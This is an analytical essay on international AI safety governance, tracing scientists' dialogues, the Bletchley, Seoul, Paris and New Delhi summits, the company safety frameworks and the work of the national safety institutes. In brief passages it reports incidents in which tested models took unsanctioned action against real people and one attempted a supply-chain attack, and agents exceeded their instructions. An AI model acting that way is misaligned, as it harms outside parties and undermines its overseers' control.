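In China, the scientists have met senior political leaders. Before the World AI Conference in July 2025, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a Politburo member. A year later, President Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* identified this as his first known mention of the risk, but doubted that China's leaders mean by it what safety researchers mean. Xi also had other sources on AI. Zheng Nanning, an academician who had signed none of the statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned in July that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

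The term "public good" has also spread, but its meaning has changed. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good. The following month, an article carried by China Daily (2025) cited Bengio for the view that "AI products" should be global public goods, and called for wider access to the technology. There was some basis for citing him, since he had published an essay titled *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, but the article left out the "global risk" part. The Venice scientists wanted governments to pay for protection. In this version, governments would share products instead, which suits China because it gives many of its models away.

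*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the French version of a global call for AI red lines launched at the UN in September 2025, was a more faithful successor to the Beijing red lines. It attracted more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

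*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that unofficial dialogues, including the Ditchley and Beijing meetings, "informed" later official negotiations. That is plausible, but the dialogues could have informed the negotiations without changing what anyone agreed to.

### The Pugwash precedent

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with Pugwash, the Cold War meetings of scientists from both blocs. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for such a meeting in 1955, and the first took place two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The movement later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, and historians often credit it with contributing to arms control treaties. Noema is not neutral, since its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue.

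IDAIS is comparable to Pugwash in one respect, since it develops proposals and builds relationships before governments are ready to use them. The first major nuclear arms control treaty came in 1963, six years after the Pugwash meeting and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened the American and Soviet leaders. The scientists' contribution to the treaty is hard to separate from the effect of the crisis.

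Its terms also show where the comparison fails. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Training an AI model is more like an underground test, since it leaves no fallout for other countries to detect. Governments owned the bombs, but private companies do most AI training and expect to profit from it. Six years is also a long time in AI, and the London signatories gave their cyber warning a deadline of one year.

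### Whom the signatories represent

An obvious criticism of the dialogues is that signatories such as Yao and Russell cannot commit China or the United States to anything. Their views may not be typical in their own countries either. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that AI doomsday warnings strike many people in China as remote and Western. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounted that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier AI as "fearmongering". Three years earlier, Chinese scientists had signed a call for governments to "rein in reckless competition".

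Agreeing also required little of the signatories. A professor who recommends spending a third of AI research budgets on safety does not control those budgets. A signature means more from someone who does control one, but no leading developer is known to spend that share on safety, including those whose executives or staff signed.

The scientists could fairly answer that they never claimed to represent anyone and offer only expert judgment. Agreement between Chinese and Western experts is useful because each government might otherwise suspect that the other side's warnings are a trick to slow it down. This answers the first criticism better than the second, because governments can infer from the agreement that a danger is probably real, but not who will pay to prevent it.

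### Applying the behavior test

Governments have done several things the scientists recommended, but mostly the less demanding ones. They hold more meetings, some collect incident reports, and the two leading powers have agreed to a channel for emergencies. None has required a safety case or made market access depend on an international audit. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern.

No government appears to have named an IDAIS statement as its reason for a law or budget. The ITU has come about as close as any official body, by using the word "informed".

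The dialogues have continued through a change of American president and a steep decline in trust between the United States and China. American policy has been less steady. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. The Oxford scientists released a similar recommendation a day later, so their statement could hardly have prompted the order. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

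Most of the rest has simpler explanations, above all the models themselves. In June 2026, two months after the London meeting, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a similar warning about AI and hacking, as Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported. Their intelligence agencies already study cyberattacks and did not need the Royal Society meeting to notice the danger. If those governments now adopt the London proposals, the scientists may deserve some credit for the details, but probably not for the decision to act.

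## The Bletchley Declaration and the institutions that followed

On 1 November 2023, the day after the Oxford scientists released their statement, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, at Bletchley Park. Unlike the scientists, these governments controlled budgets and could pass laws. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later.

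### What the governments agreed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". The governments were most concerned about frontier AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. They warned that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by failing to do what people intend. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

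The governments also said that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. This partly answers Blomquist and colleagues' worry that talk of a shared good hides who is responsible. But the governments only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans and attach no consequence to refusing.

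The declaration imposes no duties, sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and provides no money. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. Governments promised to build risk-based policies but recognized that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances", so a country that licensed every large model and one that regulated none could both claim to comply. Almost the only promise that anyone could check was to meet again in 2024, which the governments did.

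The Bletchley Declaration uses the words "public good" once, in the everyday sense rather than the economic one. The governments wanted an international network of research on frontier AI safety to provide "the best science available for policy making and the public good". Of the three claims that AI declarations tend to conflate, the governments clearly made only the mildest, that the risks cross borders. They could have used the stronger language, since the Oxford scientists had called AI safety a global public good a day earlier.

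### China's place at the summit

Some British Conservative politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, wanted Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. He replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI.

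China's reasons for endorsing the declaration are harder to document. It had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before, and staying away would have left the subject to the United States and its allies. The declaration also committed China to very little. Its references to national circumstances and to helping developing countries were close to China's own positions, and nothing in it would have required a Chinese company to change a product.

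China was absent on 2 November, when a smaller group of leaders met executives from ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to discuss the practical work of testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, all of them American allies or close partners. A British minister had said beforehand that some sessions would be for like-minded countries.

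This smaller group of eleven governments took most of the later steps. It issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and agreed to create a network of safety institutes.

| Text or body | Date | Governments | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Bletchley testing session | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
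| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| Network of institutes | November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | No |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | 2026 edition | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |

Common security aims to reassure an adversary, and an arrangement among allies can do little of that. Such an arrangement can still produce public goods, since a testing method that Japan and Canada develop together is just as useful in Shenzhen if they publish it.

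### Institutes planned before the summit

Sunak launched the British institute at the Bletchley summit, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes it as born out of the summit, but the work had begun earlier. In April 2023 his government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. He announced the institute on 26 October, six days before countries endorsed the declaration.

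The American institute has a similar history. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November. Her staff must have prepared the announcement before governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that day.

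So the declaration cannot have led to either institute, although the summit may well have sped up their creation. Sunak had announced the summit in June, which gave both governments a date by which they would want something to show. Bringing plans forward by a few months would be a real but modest effect.

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share their findings. That November and December they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the publications list of the British institute, AISI. They were able to test both models before release only because the companies let them.

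### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Yoshua Bengio chairs is more a result of Bletchley than either institute is. Sunak proposed it the week before the summit, with a panel of experts whom the participating countries would nominate, and the governments agreed to it on the second day. The declaration doesn't mention the report, but its signatories promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, and the report is the most direct attempt to do so.

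An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second, by more than 100, in February 2026. The report summarizes research and does not recommend policies, which probably helps explain why China has stayed involved. It notes, for example, that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

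The report is also the closest to a textbook global public good of everything that followed Bletchley. Anyone can download it, and one ministry's use of it doesn't limit another's. Britain pays for the secretariat, which sits inside its institute, and other countries benefit whether they contribute or not. The United States nominated a member of the panel for the first full edition and can still read the second, which it did not back.

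The report meets most of the criteria for a change in state behavior. The governments commissioned it at the summit, the report cites that mandate, and it has continued through changes of government in London and Washington. It is weaker on how much governments had to give up, because nominating an expert requires little of them and none has to act on the experts' findings.

### Seoul and the company commitments

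South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union promised to support safety institutes and to pursue innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The next day, ministers from a wider group went slightly further and said they would work out thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not endorse their statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the aim as having proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in France, but the governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris.

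Companies made the more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level. According to the UK government's announcement, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. The frameworks were due before the French summit in February 2025. By then, the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown to 20 companies.

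Freshfields, a law firm, thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had signed. In March 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. The signatories missing from the count included Zhipu, a Chinese company, as well as IBM, Mistral and Samsung.

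The dates are the best evidence that the pledge had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were promising to continue existing work. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. It is hard to think of another reason why four such different companies would do this at the same time. The pledge called for a published framework by a set date, and anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had complied.

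The companies' frameworks are less impressive. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or said what capability would make them pause development, though they had promised much the same things in Seoul. The scores reflect the researchers' own view of good practice, and aviation has had a century to develop its standards, but the thresholds are missing whichever standard is used.

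The promise to hold back would hurt a company most to keep, and it has proved the weakest. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. Its leaders argued that stopping while competitors went ahead would not make anybody safer. States that fear losing their lead reason the same way.

People have tried to use the commitments for rhetorical entrapment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information about it only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul pledge to be transparent. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments. The exchange fit Schimmelfennig's account fairly closely, since Google disputed that the principle applied to its case rather than rejecting the principle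 itself. But the parliamentarians could do little to penalize Google beyond embarrassing it.

The frameworks may have mattered more as models for legislation. The 2025 California law that requires incident reports also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to something similar. This resembles the EU's path from a vague statement at Strasbourg to negotiations over membership. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks that legislators could draw on, so a version of these rules might have appeared without the Seoul summit.

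### The network and its joint tests

The network of institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. Germany and Italy, which had agreed to the plan in Seoul, take part only through the European Union.

Its joint tests have examined how to measure AI systems. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tasks on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and compared results. Small differences in test setup could change the score, which is a serious problem if a regulator in one country is to rely on a finding from another. Later rounds covered ten languages and then AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2025 the members published methods for testing whether agents leak sensitive information, help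 with fraud or assist cyberattacks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has done useful work, but slowly. Its members first set out their points of agreement in February 2026 and completed their first guidance document in July, twenty months after the network began. The document, *Best Practice* (2026), covers the automated evaluation of language models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises outside testers on how to define what they are measuring, get a model to perform at its best, and keep records that let others compare results. The members plan to cover agents next, though companies have already been selling them for some time.

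Members of the network do not have to test anything or act on a bad result. Because the network includes no rivals, they have also avoided the hardest problem that Bucknall and colleagues raised: how rivals could evaluate models together without revealing secrets. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyberattack skills. Such findings help governments track a competitor as much as they help them prevent accidents.

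### New names and new missions

In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The staff kept most of their research program, including work on whether people could lose control of AI systems. Leaving out bias makes the institute's work, if anything, easier to defend as a public good.

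The American change went further. The Trump administration left the institute out of the Paris summit. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement of the new name kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In June, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) called the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems.

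By the following March, NIST's stated priorities for CAISI included spreading American AI through the economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

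The mission statement of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A government that believed safety was a global public good might test for these dangers, but it would have less reason to seek dominance over the standards that other countries need to test models themselves.

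In December 2025 the network followed its members in changing its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would now coordinate the group. The American center has remained a member and hosted the meeting that approved the new name. After the members published their points of agreement two months later, NIST said the center would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

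The other members may have had to accept the new name to keep the United States involved. If so, dropping a word from the name seems worthwhile as long as the testing continues, because it kept their access to the government of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

### What the institutes do in late 2026

The British institute is now much the stronger of the two. In May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. Its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

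Much of this work benefits people who did not pay for it. The institute publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for evaluating models. It also funds alignment research through a coalition that had raised £27 million by February. When the institute's testers get past a model's safeguards, they tell the company, whose fixes protect users everywhere. Britain resembles the motivated state in the worked example, but has the advantage of risking little of a national lead by paying for safety, because it has few frontier developers apart from Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American.

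But the institute has no regulatory power, and the companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. That is sensible for instructions for breaking a safeguard, but it makes the knowledge excludable.

Testing itself has also proved dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute changed its procedures as a result. In October the institute described its new security measures and published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Other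 laboratories can learn from these accounts.

The American center has a far smaller budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, while IFP, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved his bill in June. Until Congress passes a similar bill, a president can easily reshape or close the center.

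The center's leadership has also been unstable. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that politics will shape the center's findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring it more money.

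The center has also stopped publishing research on how safely certain AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was already objecting in June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 2026 model assessments that NIST still displays are of Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The center is also inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps a person do something harmful. A government that publishes the weaknesses of its rivals' models but not those of its own companies' models supplies only part of the public good, and arguably the less important part, since American models are the most capable.

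In October the center and the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. The developers are keeping the data secret, so this benchmark is excludable by design.

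At the end of November, the British institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the third prime minister it has served since Sunak founded it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham now wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI. The Bletchley signatories had named "issues of control" as a danger three years earlier but had not agreed on what to do about it.

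### How much credit Bletchley deserves

Officials now rarely cite the declaration as their reason for acting, though in 2024 the British government still presented the Seoul company pledges as building on Bletchley. Neither the announcement of the network's new name nor the American center's mission statement mentions the declaration. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, explained the government's plans to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) by pointing to a summer of incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions. A month later the Cabinet Office announced new defenses against AI risks, a decision the incidents explain well enough without the declaration.

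The institutes' survival is more impressive. The British one has kept its funding through a change of party and a further change of prime minister, and the American one still exists under a president who revoked the order that accompanied its creation. But both governments wanted to know what the models could do, and they could have wanted that for purely national reasons. The network is better evidence that the summits had an effect, because no country could have created it alone and its members planned it in Seoul, although keeping it has required little of them.

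The spread of institutes is weak evidence that the declaration changed state behavior. Besides Britain and the United States, at least eleven countries have set one up, including Japan, Canada, India, Brazil and China, and all of them were at Bletchley. But Sunak invited countries that already mattered in AI or cared about it, and these were the most likely to build an institute anyway. More than half of the countries that endorsed the declaration, including Chile and Rwanda, are not among the countries counted here.

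Australia endorsed the declaration in 2023 but did not open an institute until 2026. In 2025, Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, flew there to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organize the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. Shen has an interest in thinking the visit was useful, but the timing suggests that the British example, spread by visiting experts, influenced Australia more than its endorsement of the declaration did.

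## The Paris and New Delhi summits

Britain and the United States did the most to start the summit series, and both had new governments by the Paris summit in February 2025. Keir Starmer's Labour Party had defeated the Conservatives the previous July, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the meeting. Neither government signed the Paris statement. A year later in New Delhi, both signed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". The two summits are a fair test of whether the Bletchley language bound governments that had not chosen it.

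### The Paris statement

About 60 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It was much easier to approve than a treaty, which would have taken months at least. The Council of the EU's 2025 document of the same title records that EU member states endorsed the statement unanimously in a written vote that opened on 5 February and closed the following evening.

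At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. In Paris they listed safety as one of several qualities, promising AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warning or the point that developers of powerful models have a special responsibility. Most of the Paris statement concerns jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries.

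"Public good" had also acquired a different meaning. The Bletchley governments used the phrase once, in its everyday sense. The Paris signatories welcomed a new platform for "public interest AI" that would support "digital public goods", a UN term for open software, data and models that help with development. Supporting these goods is a version of the claim that AI itself should be open to all, and has little to do with paying for protection against dangerous models.

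In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas welcomed the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion and the future of work. The Australian government, which signed the Paris statement, thought it built on the two earlier declarations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

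### Why the United States and Britain refused

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. The best clues are Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit and press reports of the negotiations. Vance opened by remarking that the conference had once been named after AI safety and that he had come to discuss something else (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He then said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

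The Press Association story in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans disliked the statement's references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. That is plausible, since the statement contained very little about frontier safety for them to reject. Vance's speech was a clearer break with Bletchley than the US decision not to sign.

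Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, struggled to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Tasioulas thought the refusal partly reflected a wish to stay aligned with Washington, and UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

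Britain's explanation for not signing has some support. The Paris text was weaker than Bletchley's on the dangers Britain cared about, and three days after the summit the British government renamed its safety institute to emphasize security. But a country that finds a statement too weak can usually sign it and state its objections, and Britain did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

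China signed the Paris statement, which praised the Bletchley summit, but the United Kingdom, which had hosted that summit, did not. President Xi Jinping sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who outranked the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley. Chinese research institutions also used the Paris summit to present the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Signing required nothing new of China, which had been asking for more help for developing countries since before Bletchley. Vance urged other countries not to buy cheap technology from authoritarian governments, and DW reported his warning alongside the recent success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

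### Whether anyone held them to Bletchley

The list of signatories is public, so anyone could see which governments had refused to sign. In the earlier formula for rhetorical entrapment, *p* is therefore 1, and the prediction depends only on *c*, the credibility a government loses by refusing.

For Britain, *c* was small but apparently above zero. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued the same day, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), that the refusal damaged the country's standing on AI. The closest anyone came to accusing Britain of breaking with Bletchley was in the House of Lords on 29 April. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul text, and asked whether the government was "going backwards". According to Hansard (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, replied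 that it was "most certainly not", and cited the AI Security Institute as proof. When another peer asked which words Britain had wanted removed, Vallance offered to write to her.

Ministers evidently felt that they had to answer. Vallance had already given the official reasons in a written answer in February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The same day, an MP asked how the refusal had affected Britain's reputation. Vallance's colleague Feryal Clark replied in March that Britain had worked hard to agree a text and was still eager to take part in the summits "started at Bletchley Park" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July, five months after the summit, another minister, Twycross (2025), was still explaining the decision in a letter to a peer, in nearly the same words the spokesperson had used in February.

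This is a mild form of what Schimmelfennig described. Britain did not dispute the principle of cooperating on AI safety, and it justified its refusal to sign by claiming to take security more seriously than the signatories did. But the reminders did not change its decision, and they could hardly have done so, because refusing to sign in Paris broke no promise Britain had made at Bletchley. Governments there had agreed to cooperate, but not to endorse the declarations of later summits.

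The Trump administration behaved as if *c* were negative. It was not attached to what the Biden administration had endorsed, and some of its supporters rewarded it for leaving. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from the safety debates of the British and Korean summits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) that the speech had made clear that the government "wanted no part of those efforts". President Emmanuel Macron defended the need for rules, but he was hosting a summit meant to attract investment and had little to gain by accusing his most powerful guest of bad faith. No government appears to have told the United States that it was breaking with Bletchley.

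Neither the United States nor Britain faced visible consequences abroad for declining to sign the Paris statement. Both stayed in the network of safety institutes, which held its second meeting in Paris during the summit, and other governments kept inviting them to the summits. Trump was imposing tariffs on European and British steel at the time, but for reasons unrelated to AI. Downing Street said it wasn't worried about upsetting France.

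### The New Delhi declaration

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India wanted to widen the agenda from frontier risks to the use of AI for economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

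The list includes the United States, Britain and China. It also includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel, despite the conflicts between them. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the embassy's copy of the list.

The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives that others may join, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful AI uses that countries can copy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories also promise to respect "national sovereignty", so it is hard to imagine a national policy that would contradict the text.

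The declaration does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control or the Bletchley summit, and it does not use the word "safety". In the closest passage, a short one headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories say that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects". They endorse technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Anyone may use the library, so it could become a small public good in the economists' sense if developers contribute useful tests to it, but the declaration does not commit any government to supplying anything.

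| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is called shared | Risks, above all from frontier AI | Access to AI, and concern about its effects on work and energy | The benefits of AI |
| What is promised | Joint research, risk-based national policies, another summit | A platform for public-interest AI, studies of jobs and energy, more dialogue | Further cooperation through voluntary initiatives |
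| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why both signed in New Delhi

The American government does not seem to have explained why it signed the New Delhi declaration, but there is little sign that its position had changed. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to join a statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. The following month it sent a White House adviser to the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, where, according to Brookings, she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Almost everything in the New Delhi declaration is compatible with that policy. The declaration does not contain "sustainable" or "inclusive", the words the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. Their absence removed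 an obstacle to American support, though it may be a coincidence, since India had its own reasons for preferring "welfare for all".

The declaration's wording was nearly settled nine days before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft dated 10 February that matches the final text almost word for word. The final text adds no warning about frontier risk.

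Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi text is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In 2025 it objected that the Paris text was unclear about global governance and avoided hard questions about national security, yet the New Delhi text mentions neither subject. Perhaps officials expected less of a declaration that was openly about development. The simpler explanation is that in 2026 Britain could sign without diverging from the United States, which makes Downing Street's denial of American influence in Paris less convincing.

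### Two readings of the summits

On one reading, the norm that began to form at Bletchley failed its first test. The United States, the most important country in AI, publicly rejected it and won some praise at home for doing so. The New Delhi declaration then left out catastrophic risk, and nearly all the Bletchley governments signed it. Their silence may be stronger evidence against the norm than the American refusal. Britain had felt obliged to justify not signing in Paris, but by 2026 nobody seems to have expected a summit declaration to mention catastrophic risk, so governments had no need to explain its absence.

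The other reading is that safety work moved out of the leaders' declarations and into technical bodies, where it survived. In Paris, a separate "Trust in AI" track covered the network of institutes, the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs and the companies' safety commitments. In New Delhi, too, much of the serious talk about safety happened in side meetings. At one, described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that developers and governments should occasionally slow down or even pause to test and audit their systems. He also reported that 25 organizations in nine countries had published accounts of how they follow the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. Singapore's digital minister promised a new edition of its research priorities, which came out three months later. Malaysia's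 digital minister presented a safety network for Southeast Asia and argued that such institutions must outlast the governments that set them up and be able to enforce their standards.

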